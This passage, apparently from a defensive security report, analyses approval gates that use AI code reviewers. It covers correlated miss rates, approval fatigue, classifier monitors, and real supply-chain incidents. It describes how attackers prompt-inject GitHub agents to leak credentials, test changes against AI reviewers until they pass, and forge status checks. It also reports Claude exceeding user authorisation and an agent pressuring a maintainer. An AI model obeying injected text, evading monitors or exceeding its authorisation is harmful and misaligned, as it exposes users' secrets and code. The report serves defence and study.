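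The ten-attempt column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier outcomes. In practice, an attacker can raise that chance by reading the objections to a rejected change and removing whatever the reviewers noticed. Submitting an identical change ten times may gain little, because reviewers who reliably recognise a flaw will recognise it each time. An engineer who has rejected three odd pull requests from one account will probably look harder at the fourth, but a reviewer agent with no record of those rejections can't take them into account.

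A team can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous replaces most requests for the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the tool stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. With a joint miss rate of 4%, a limit of three attempts would cut an attacker's overall chance of success from 34% to about 12%.

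A miss rate of 20% may be optimistic. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight leading models the diffs of 350 pull requests, and they found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Two models that each missed 69% of the issues would both miss 48% of them, even if their errors were unrelated. Some of the issues may have been minor, so the miss rate for harmful code could be different.

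### What people catch when they review code

Experiments with human reviewers also give miss rates well above 20%. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities by hand. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

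In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review code that accepted outside data without checking it properly, a common and well-understood mistake. At least three years of work as a developer was reported by 105 of them. Participants found the vulnerability more often when the code made an attack easy to picture. Some who had missed it found it once the researchers told them the code was vulnerable, but 60 of the 146 still could not find it.

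That result suggests that some reviewers miss vulnerabilities because they are not looking for them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) later tested this in an experiment with 150 participants. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement. A second reviewer with a specific task may therefore add more than one who repeats the general review.

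The formula treats a and b as fixed, but one reviewer's comments can change how the other reads the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with and without an AI-generated review. The experts accepted most of the AI's points and concentrated on the lines it had marked. They reported more minor problems than experts working alone, but did not report a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. If the AI misses the harmful line, its comments may draw the human reviewer's attention away from it too.

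Participants in all four experiments reviewed unfamiliar code and had little to lose if they were wrong. The payments engineer knows his service and will have to repair it if it breaks, so he might do better. He might also do worse, because he reviews changes between other tasks and nobody has told him that this one is a test.

People also reject good work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge changes from those projects. Among the changes were 47 written by humans and already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of these. If two reviewers each accepted 68% of such changes independently, both would approve only 46% of them. The maintainers may have been stricter than usual because their decisions did not affect the real projects. Still, requiring a second approval delays some good changes as well as stopping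 some bad ones.

### Approval fatigue

The best recent figures on approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, come from Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask users to allow or refuse actions such as running a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

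A high acceptance rate alone does not show fatigue, since users should accept 97% of requests if 97% are safe. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned on a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they could be critical when a question seemed to deserve thought.

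Anthropic then ran an experiment through a research company, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

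Anthropic's counts can be used to calculate how a person and a classifier would have performed together. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. That leaves 110 commands that both missed, or 10.4%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have been expected to miss about 100, so the correlation was low, roughly 0.09.

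Adding the classifier as a second check on a person would have reduced misses from 910 to 110, while adding a person to the classifier would have reduced them only from 116 to 110. The testers' errors were nearly independent of the classifier's, but they made too many for that independence to help much. If an attacker had controlled the classifier, the testers would have been the only protection, and they missed 86% of the commands.

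Those figures don't directly measure miss rates in code review. A permission prompt interrupts other work and often encourages a quick answer, whereas reviewing a pull request is a separate task. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to code review, because a colleague who approves thirty dependency updates a week is in a similar position.

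The classifier did worse on a harder test, a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user had authorised. Anthropic collected the cases, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A second reviewer could make a similar mistake by treating the first approval as evidence that somebody had already dealt with the problem.

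### Separate authors with shared mistakes

In safety-critical systems, several teams can each write a program for the same task, and the system follows the majority. Decades ago, engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail at different times. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than unrelated errors would have produced.

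This can happen even when nobody copies anyone else, because some inputs are harder than others. Harmful code changes can also vary in how hard they are to catch. Suppose half of them are obvious and half are subtle, and the shop's two reviewers each miss 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both reviewers miss 0.25% of the obvious changes and 12.25% of the subtle ones. Together they miss 6.25% of all harmful changes, compared with the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall.

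An attacker who submits only subtle changes, rather than an average mix, would get 12.25% of them past both reviewers, about three times the 4% the shop would calculate by multiplying 20% by 20%.

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

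Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A team that picks the two strongest models may therefore get less variety than it expects. Different company names don't guarantee different errors either. Kim and colleagues found two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

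These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so none of them can be used as r in the formula. Approval is the only wrong verdict on a harmful change, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree, and the relevant figure for a gate is how often both are wrong at once.

In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable, and sound reviewers should agree about them. But the gap shows that assuming independence can lead to large errors when the reviewers have learned from similar material.

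Using another company's model can still help. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes Rubber Duck, an experimental agent that critiques the plans, code and tests of Copilot's coding agent. If the coding agent runs one of Anthropic's Claude models, Rubber Duck runs OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GitHub reasons that a model checking its own work has the same blind spots that produced its mistakes.

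On a set of programming tasks, adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Anthropic's stronger model, Opus. In one case, it detected that a new scheduler would exit as soon as it started, without running any jobs. The reported comparison was with Sonnet working alone, so any second reviewer may have produced part of the gain. The test also measured whether the agents completed their tasks, not whether they would stop a harmful change.

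### Copilot's several reviewers

GitHub has since built multiple reviewers into Copilot code review. 송 (2026) explains the arithmetic in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. If one run has a 60% chance of spotting a bug, at least one of two independent runs will spot it 84% of the time, and at least one of three will spot it 94% of the time. GitHub found that the gains from repeating one model shrink after the third run because, as a result of its training, the model rarely catches certain bugs no matter how many times it runs.

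The three levels of Copilot review deal with this differently. In September, GitHub introduced several agents at the Lite level (*Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review*, 2026). Lite now runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna four times and combines the results by vote. Balanced runs GPT-6.1 Sol three times, and GPT-6 Astra checks and merges the findings. Only Max uses different models for the reviewers themselves, with eight reviewers on three models. In August, GitHub (2026) had recommended Balanced for complex or security-sensitive code.

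Adding reviewers raised GitHub's estimated catch rate much less than it would have if the reviewers' misses were independent. The Balanced level, with three reviewers, caught 61% of issues, and Max, with eight, caught 67%. If Balanced's three reviewers were equally good and their misses were unrelated, eight such reviewers would catch about 92%. The comparison is rough, because Help Net Security reports that GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews and the other levels on a much larger and more varied set. The step that combines the reviewers' findings also discards some of them. Even so, the 25-point gap suggests that the reviewers share many of the remaining misses.

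Whether more reviewers make a gate stricter also depends on how the system combines their verdicts. At the two-approval gate in the formula, one objection stops the change. Under Lite's voting rule, an objection counts only if enough reviewers raise it. If four independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a backdoor, the chance that at least one notices it is 97%, but the chance that at least two do is 82%, and that at least three do is only 48%.

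송 gives GitHub's example of why it filters findings. Three reviewers examined a change to a product cache, which stores product data for quick access. All three noticed that the code confused seconds with milliseconds, and two noticed that the cache would keep out-of-date product names. Only one reviewer raised the third finding, a false alarm about missing products. Requiring two votes removed the false alarm and kept both real bugs, but requiring three would have removed one of the real bugs. No threshold is right for every pull request, so the higher levels use an agent to check each finding.

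Auto mode's classifier shows how such filtering can let more violations through. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and errs on the side of blocking. That stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had exceeded its authority. The same model then reconsiders only the flagged actions, which cut the wrongly blocked share to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A second review that can only withdraw objections makes a gate more convenient but less strict. For payment code, the shop would do better to send every security objection to an engineer, even if all the other reviewers disagree with it.

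### What ReviewBench measures

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced the benchmark that GitHub uses to compare these arrangements. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), it contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. GitHub gathered possible issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then merged the duplicates and assessed the rest. The main score is the share of these known issues that a reviewer finds.

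GitHub compared GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and combinations of the two, each with a budget of $3 per review. The best combination caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement using a single model. Combining the models therefore reduced the number of missed critical bugs by about one-eighth, though about a third of all critical bugs still got past both.

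The true gain could be smaller. GitHub points out that the mixed options include the single-model ones, so the best mixed result can never be lower than the best single-model result. Allowing mixing also gave GitHub more arrangements to choose from. Picking the best result on the same 219 pull requests favours the longer list, even if some of the differences are luck.

The benchmark may also hide some correlated misses. If every person, tool and model that contributed to the list of known issues missed a bug, the benchmark doesn't penalize reviewers for missing it too. An AI judge decides whether a reviewer's findings are valid, and Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from their own company. Their judges were marking multiple-choice answers, and matching a finding against a known issue may leave less room for that bias.

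GitHub also tested Lite's four-run design on live pull requests. Measured recall, the share of issues found, was 13.6% higher than with a single reviewer, and each review cost 8% less. But GitHub infers live recall from how much reviewing people still do afterwards. If engineers relax because Copilot has already commented, they will raise fewer issues, and Copilot's recall will appear to rise. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests this could happen.

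ReviewBench's pull requests come from ordinary open-source work, and nobody wrote them to get a harmful change past a particular reviewer, so the benchmark does not test against deliberate deception. Using two models that miss different things can help with honest mistakes, but an attacker can try a change on both in advance and submit it only if it gets past both.

### What makes two approvals distinct

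Two approvals protect the shop only to the extent that an attacker has to succeed twice, and separate accounts do not guarantee that. Two reviewer agents with different names could run the same model under the same instructions. If that model tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, both agents would probably approve a change that contains it.

Two reviewers that run on different models can still share an operator. If the same administrator can edit both agents' instructions, or one system stores both agents' tokens, an attacker who takes over that account or system controls both verdicts. In the formula, a and b are then both 1, so the probability that the change gets through is also 1. The same applies to two human approvals if one stolen administrator account can reset both engineers' passwords.

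A misleading summary can cause otherwise independent reviewers to miss the same harmful change. Suppose one harmful change in ten has a description that fools both the agent and the engineer, and each independently misses 11% of the rest. Each misses about 20% overall, so neither looks unusually careless. But both miss the same change about 11% of the time, nearly three times the 4% expected if all their misses were independent. Using models from different companies may not prevent this, since a firm assurance of safety lowered the detection rate of all six models in the framing study by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

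The summary can come from the AI reviewer instead of the author. If Copilot reviews the payment change and the engineer approves it after reading only Copilot's overview, his approval depends on Copilot's account of the code. Anyone who misled Copilot has then misled him too.

Anthropic designed its classifier to avoid a link of this kind. The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. When Anthropic tried including Claude's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude had exceeded its authority. The shop can apply the same idea to people by asking the engineer to read the diff and record a verdict before he opens the agent's comments. This takes longer than starting from the agent's findings, so the shop might reserve it for changes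 to payments and login.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises Anthropic's October 2026 account of its own development process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code and reviews every pull request before a person sees it. Another agent reads the diff in a fresh session, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, but it may well have the same blind spots. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk group. Changes in the lowest group need no human approval, so the code's author and all its reviewers can be instances of Claude. The other safeguards for these changes are tests, staged releases and the ability to switch a feature off.

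The shop can use Anthropic's method to check how distinct its own reviewers are. It would plant known faults in test pull requests that can't reach production, then record the agent's and the engineer's verdicts separately. The relevant figure is the share of faults that both miss while both are honest, or the engineer's own miss rate if somebody has compromised the agent. A test of 100 faults would give only a rough estimate of either figure, and faults that colleagues invent may be easier to spot than those of a determined attacker.

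## How approval gates have failed in reported incidents

Most of the attackers in reported incidents didn't need a reviewer to make a mistake. Some changed code after the review or ran it before anyone had approved it. Others used accounts with permission to skip the review. A more accurate reviewer, human or AI, would have made little difference in those cases. These incidents therefore provide different evidence from tests in which a company plants faults in its own pull requests to measure how well its reviewers spot harmful code.

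### Three attacks from before AI approvals

The SolarWinds attackers avoided code review by inserting their code during the build. The company had no check that the finished program matched the reviewed source, so it signed the altered program and shipped it as a normal update. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. Two months later, the White House said that the intruders had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

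In XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, the attacker was one of the maintainers, the people in charge of the project. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered a backdoor in March 2024 while investigating logins that took about half a second longer than usual. In his post to the oss-security mailing list, he traced it to that maintainer. He considered whether someone had taken over the maintainer's computer, but thought the maintainer was more likely to be directly involved.

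That maintainer had contributed for about two years and could accept changes and publish releases. In 2022, other accounts had complained about slow progress and pressed the original maintainer to share control. A gate that relied on a maintainer's approval could not stop the attacker once the attacker had become a maintainer. Part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged releases, so a colleague who read every commit in the public repository would not have seen all of it. The affected versions reached test editions of several Linux distributions, but there is no confirmed case of the backdoor's use.

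In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension, which brings Amazon's AI assistant into a popular code editor. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said in a security bulletin that its build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code directly to the extension's repository, without having to persuade a reviewer, and the release process included it automatically. AWS found that the malicious code reached users but could not run because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS revoked the token and published a clean version.

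### A campaign that started workflows by opening pull requests

Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw tried to break into the pipelines of well-known public projects. StepSecurity, the security company that identified the campaign, reported that the account described itself as a security research agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories. StepSecurity dates the start to 21 February and lists at least seven targets, including Microsoft projects.

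Two of the nine repositories belonged to Datadog, the monitoring company where Hamsen and his colleagues work. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and checks them with BewAIre, which uses language models to classify each change as benign or malicious. BewAIre alerts Datadog's security staff, who decide what to do, but it does not approve changes itself.

The first hostile pull request arrived at 5:26:25 a.m. UTC on 27 February. A workflow in the repository started automatically and ran the attacker's command 17 seconds later. BewAIre, the AI reviewer, raised an alert 16 seconds after that. The command failed, but the attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked within 15 seconds. BewAIre correctly flagged both pull requests, but the attacker's code ran anyway because the workflow did not wait for a verdict.

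The workflow had permission to write to the repository, and the attacker used that permission to add a branch containing a harmless commit. Datadog's other rules prevented anything worse. Code could enter the main branch only through a pull request, the attacker could not alter release tags, and workflows could neither create nor approve pull requests. Without that last restriction, the attacker might have used the workflow's own permissions to approve a pull request. Hamsen and colleagues found no critical secrets at risk, and Datadog merged a fix 11 hours after the first attempt.

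BewAIre examines each change in two stages, and the second can use more context, such as the author's background. On 690 test changes, Datadog found that adding the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. If those changes resemble Datadog's normal mix, the first stage alone would produce about 250 false alarms a week. The accuracy figures correspond to 18 errors before and one after, and since no false alarms remained, that one error was a missed malicious change. One miss could be a small or large share of the malicious changes, depending on how many the test contained.

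Later that morning, the same account opened two issues containing prompt injection in Datadog's main agent repository, where a workflow uses Claude to assign incoming issues to teams. One asked Claude to edit the list of code owners. Claude identified both attempts and continued with its normal task. The requested edit named an account that did not exist, so it would not have given anyone the power to approve changes. Hamsen and colleagues also concluded that even a successful attack on this workflow could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

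Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the worst damage in the campaign. According to SC Media, the attacker deleted many of Trivy's older releases and published a malicious file on OpenVSX, a site that distributes extensions for code editors. Aqua removed the file and revoked the token used to publish it. The attacker's usual method was to open a harmless-looking pull request, get code to run in the target's workflow and steal a GitHub token. The theft could succeed even if a reviewer rejected the pull request.

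Outsiders' posts have also triggered workflows without deceiving an AI reviewer. *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign* (2026), by the security company Radware, reports a coordinated campaign that used issues, pull requests and comments. The Register reported on 29 October that posts made on 1 September were aimed at workflows in 61 repositories. Radware describes the method as command injection, in which a program runs outside text as a command. It reports evidence that commands ran, as well as attempts to take data from the pipelines, but these do not confirm a theft. The workflows lacked a control to stop them from treating strangers' text as commands.

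Google Cloud describes a related weakness that a group known as TeamPCP exploited in some of its attacks between February and May 2026. The group abused a GitHub setting that lets a pull request start a workflow with access to the main repository's secrets and permission to write to that repository. If a team uses this setting carelessly, a stranger's pull request gains some of the powers that the source gate is supposed to protect.

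### Accounts that already had permission

On 8 October 2026, two GitHub accounts used their write access to hundreds of repositories to add a workflow that looked like a routine security check but stole credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that researchers at the security company Socket found the workflow in tens of thousands of repositories in all. The researchers regard the attack as a new version of GhostAction, a campaign that first appeared in 2025.

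One of the affected projects belonged to Uber, and the account still had write permission there because its owner had originally written the project. Some of the other repositories had been inactive for a decade, so probably no one was reviewing changes to them. A day after the attack, the file was still on the main branches that Socket examined. Socket confirmed that the workflow had run in affected repositories but had not seen any malicious packages published as a result. A rule requiring another person's approval could have stopped the direct commits, unless the accounts were exempt as administrators.

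Pull requests may have little to do with how an attacker gains entry. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began the following month, on 10 November, and used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The attacker used them to test whether each account had write permission. About 92% were still open when the security company Aikido counted them, so the attacker did not need anyone to merge them.

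Once an account passed the test, the attacker pushed malicious code that ran in a workflow and collected secrets. Within a minute, the attacker reverted the change and deleted the workflow's logs. The malware also forged passing status checks to get around branch protection. If a team had not restricted who could report a check's result, the attacker could bypass the checks at the source gate as well as the reviewer.

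The malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out their secrets. That is about 3% of the number that received a test pull request. Replacing the stolen passwords and tokens does not fully repair the damage, because the attacker also changed access settings in victims' cloud accounts. The shop could have lost its card-processing key this way if its ordinary workflows could access the key. Hamsen and colleagues recommend keeping such secrets in protected environments.

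More than 10,000 of the November pull requests went to repositories that the stolen account did not own. A contractor's stolen account can therefore expose a company even if its own employees' accounts are secure. Accounts affected by October's GhostAction attack were significantly more likely to be affected in November. Aikido thinks different attackers carried out the two attacks, so some victims may not have replaced credentials stolen in October.

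### Harmful code in trusted releases

Since SolarWinds, attackers have again delivered malicious code through a company's own release process. Microsoft found malicious code in 32 packages published under a Red Hat name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attackers had compromised the project's pipeline and used its legitimate publishing workflow, so the packages carried genuine provenance signatures. Customers who checked the signatures could confirm that the packages came from the expected pipeline, but could not tell that attackers controlled it.

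Attackers can also redirect an existing release tag, the label for a particular version, to different code. Many teams use a tag to run trivy-action, a tool that adds the Trivy scanner to their pipelines. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that attackers had redirected 76 of the tool's 77 release tags to code that stole credentials. A team that used one of those tags would start running the new code without changing its own repository, so it would have no pull request to review, however many approvals it required. To prevent this, either the tool's owners have to protect their tags or the teams using it have to specify an exact version that nobody can replace.

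The Megalodon campaign of May 2026 affected more than 5,000 repositories. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* describes a package whose maintainer published a clean version and then, unknowingly, compromised ones. The attacker had altered the code on GitHub without ever gaining access to the maintainer's npm account. Of the recent attacks covered here, this one depended most clearly on a person letting harmful code through. However, the maintainer believed he was releasing his own project's code, so the incident doesn't show a reviewer reading a suspicious change and being persuaded to accept it.

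### Demonstrations and a maintainer's refusal

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed a prompt injection method that an attacker could use to make AI agents on GitHub leak credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the method worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

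Claude Code Security Review is supposed to find dangerous changes, so this result matters for teams that use AI reviewers. The attacker did not need the agent to approve anything, so a team that only lets its agent comment on pull requests could still have a token stolen if the agent can access it. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not that criminals had used it.

A second disclosure, in July, involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let teams describe a workflow in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, researchers at Noma Labs showed that a stranger could post a public issue and get the agent to reveal data from an organisation's private repositories. This was possible because the same agent could read both the issue and the private repositories.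 Limiting the agent's access would have prevented the leak even if the prompt injection had succeeded.

In another 2026 demonstration, by the security company PromptArmor, an agent that decides on permission requests approved a harmful installation. This gate protects a developer's machine and does not control code merges.

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a more encouraging result. An AI agent pressed a real human maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A single refusal can't show how often maintainers would give in. The XZ attacker also had far more time, since people pressed that project's maintainer as part of a process that lasted years.

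### Approvals, permissions and paths around the gate

The table compares the ten real attacks. It leaves out the demonstrations, the maintainer test and TeamPCP's wider activity, which included many separate attacks. For attacks with several causes, the table lists the one that did most to defeat the gate.

| Attack | Reviewer | Main cause | Control that was missing or worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Avoided | The attackers altered the code during the build. | Missing: a check of the build against the source |
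| XZ Utils | The attacker was a maintainer | One person could accept and release changes. | Missing: an independent check of changes and releases |
| Amazon Q | Avoided | A token had excessive permissions. | Missing: a narrower token and a check before release |
| hackerbot-claw | Avoided | Opening a pull request started a workflow. | Worked at Datadog: branch rules and limits on workflows |
| Posts found by Radware | Avoided | Workflows ran outside text as commands. | Missing: safe handling of outside text |
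| trivy-action | Avoided | The attackers redirected release tags. | Missing: tags that nobody can redirect |
| Red Hat packages | Avoided | The attackers controlled the release pipeline. | Missing: protection of the pipeline |
| Megalodon package | Unaware at release | The maintainer published altered code. | Missing: a check of the code before release |
| GhostAction, October 2026 | Avoided | Accounts had write permission to many projects. | Missing: removal of unneeded permissions |
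| November 2026 campaign | Avoided or overpowered | The attacker used stolen accounts and forged checks. | Missing: restricted secrets and trusted sources for checks |

Two of the ten attacks depended mainly on the person who approved or released the code. In XZ Utils that person was apparently the attacker, and in the Megalodon case he did not know about the change. Three attacks depended mainly on stolen accounts or excessive permissions, and the other five bypassed the gate. These categories overlap. At Datadog, for example, the attacker bypassed the gate and then used the workflow's write permission.

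None of the ten incidents is a confirmed production compromise caused by an AI reviewer's approval that counted toward the required approvals. This is weak evidence that such approvals are safe, because GitHub did not let Copilot's approvals count until September 2026, and at least half of the attacks happened before then. A company that suffered such a compromise might also describe it only as malicious code in a pull request. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know which approvals the branch required and who or what gave them.

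### Why the cases give no rate

Two of the ten attacks (20%) depended on an approval. If each affected repository were counted separately, the share would be close to zero, because the October and November campaigns reached tens of thousands of repositories. Neither figure is the probability that an AI reviewer would approve a harmful change. Calculating that would require the number of harmful changes AI reviewers had examined and the number of those they had approved.

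*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly, 2026) comes closer to measuring attempts. It searched public text on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems and found 2,281 examples in issues, pull requests and comments, or 16 per million items. Only about one item in 3.3 million was an attack on another party's agent. If both rates refer to the same collection, it contained roughly 143 million items and a little over 40 attacks, so about 98% of the hidden text had some other purpose. Some projects used it to restrict what agents could do, influence what agents wrote or coordinate their own agents.

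Nakibly found that the attacks targeted maintainers' own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code and running pipelines, so attackers are trying to influence AI reviewers, even if such attempts are rare. The rate of one attack in 3.3 million items does not measure a reviewer's chance of being deceived, because agents with the power to approve anything probably never read most of those items. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would not count a pull request with a visible but false description.

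Successful attacks are especially likely to be missing from public reports. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed logins, and a faster backdoor might have remained in place. In the November campaign, the attacker deleted logs within a minute, and the malware had settings for private repositories, where outside researchers could not look for it. If a reviewer agent approved a well-disguised backdoor, the record would show an ordinary approval, with nothing to prompt an investigation.

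Attackers also choose methods that exploit weak defences. Someone with a stolen administrator account has little reason to spend days writing a change to deceive Copilot. If companies restrict their tokens and protect their pipelines, deceiving the reviewer may become the easier option. The small number of known attacks on approvals could therefore rise even if AI reviewers become more accurate.

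## What separation of duties and independent verification can stop

An attacker who fully controls the verdicts of the shop's reviewer agent can make it approve a pull request that sends one refund in every thousand to his own card. The shop's policy also requires a payments engineer to approve refund code, so the change can't merge yet. But the agent's approval alone is enough to merge a change to a help page, and the agent may hold credentials that let the attacker do more than approve changes.

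Separation of duties limits what an attacker gains by compromising the AI reviewer, because other parties still control the code, the build and the release. Independent verification can stop a bad change without relying on anything the reviewer reported. How much either helps depends on whether the attacker uses a false approval or bypasses approval altogether.

### Taking powers away from the agent

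GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. Copilot code review is a separate product, but the design is a useful model for any reviewer agent.

Normally, all the programs in a GitHub Actions job share one machine, where they can read credentials stored in settings and files. A deceived agent could find a token there and publish it in a comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and keeps the credentials outside it. To call its language model, the agent sends requests to a separate program that holds the secret key and forwards them. Another program does the same for outside tools, and a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

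The agent needs compilers and source code to do its job, so GitHub lets it read most of the machine's files, though hiding them all would be safer. The agent can't alter those files, and GitHub covers selected folders with empty ones to hide their contents.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, advises against giving review bots deployment keys or write access to secrets. The shop's key for charging cards should stay in the production environment, and no review job should run there.

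The Noma Labs demonstration showed that read access can be dangerous even without secrets, so the shop should let its reviewer read only the repository under review.

Copilot's reviewer has run behind a firewall by default since July, but GitHub (2026) warned that the firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners, the machines that some companies supply for their own pipelines. GitHub advises large companies to run each agent job on a fresh machine and destroy the machine afterwards. A hostile pull request then can't leave anything behind that affects the next review.

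Agentic Workflows also ignores pull requests from forks (copies that outsiders make of a repository) unless the team allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. That default suits the shop, whose engineers all work in one repository. An open-source project that kept this default would get no automated review of most outside contributions, the ones it has most reason to check.

### Instructions that the author cannot edit

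Until July 2026, Copilot took its review instructions from the base branch, the version of the code that a pull request would merge into. If that branch was protected, an author had to get new instructions approved before they could affect a review. GitHub then switched to taking the instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. The switch is convenient and adds little risk when the reviewer only comments, but the old arrangement was safer for a reviewer whose approval counts.

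GitHub advises companies to protect instruction files with rules that require a person to approve any edit before it reaches the main branch. But Copilot uses the edited file to review the pull request that contains it, before anyone has approved the edit.

The shop can close the gap with a required check that blocks any pull request changing a file Copilot takes instructions from until a person approves it. The same check should cover skills and the setup file that prepares Copilot's environment. A company that builds its own reviewer agent has the simpler option of loading the instructions from the main branch and giving the model the proposed version only as material to review. The pull request's author then can't change the reviewer's actual instructions, although the model may still follow an instruction it finds in the material.

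### A restricted output and a separate approver

In Agentic Workflows, the agent never writes directly to the repository. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how the agent fills in a structured request, which separate jobs carry out if the team's settings permit. The team chooses which actions to allow and can limit their number, for example to three new pull requests per run. Other steps remove secrets and unwanted links. GitHub concludes that "even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify repository state".

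A request form for the shop's reviewer could have three fields: the commit it reviewed, a verdict, and the line numbers of any problems. A compromised agent couldn't use this form to publish a password, push code or overwhelm the engineers with comments. It could still enter "approve" for the harmful refund change. That verdict would pass every filter because it would be in the right format, within the limits and free of secrets.

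The word "directly" also limits GitHub's conclusion. *Safe Outputs* notes that teams can configure outputs that merge pull requests automatically. On such a team, a compromised agent doesn't need write permission to get a change merged, because another job may merge it at the agent's request.

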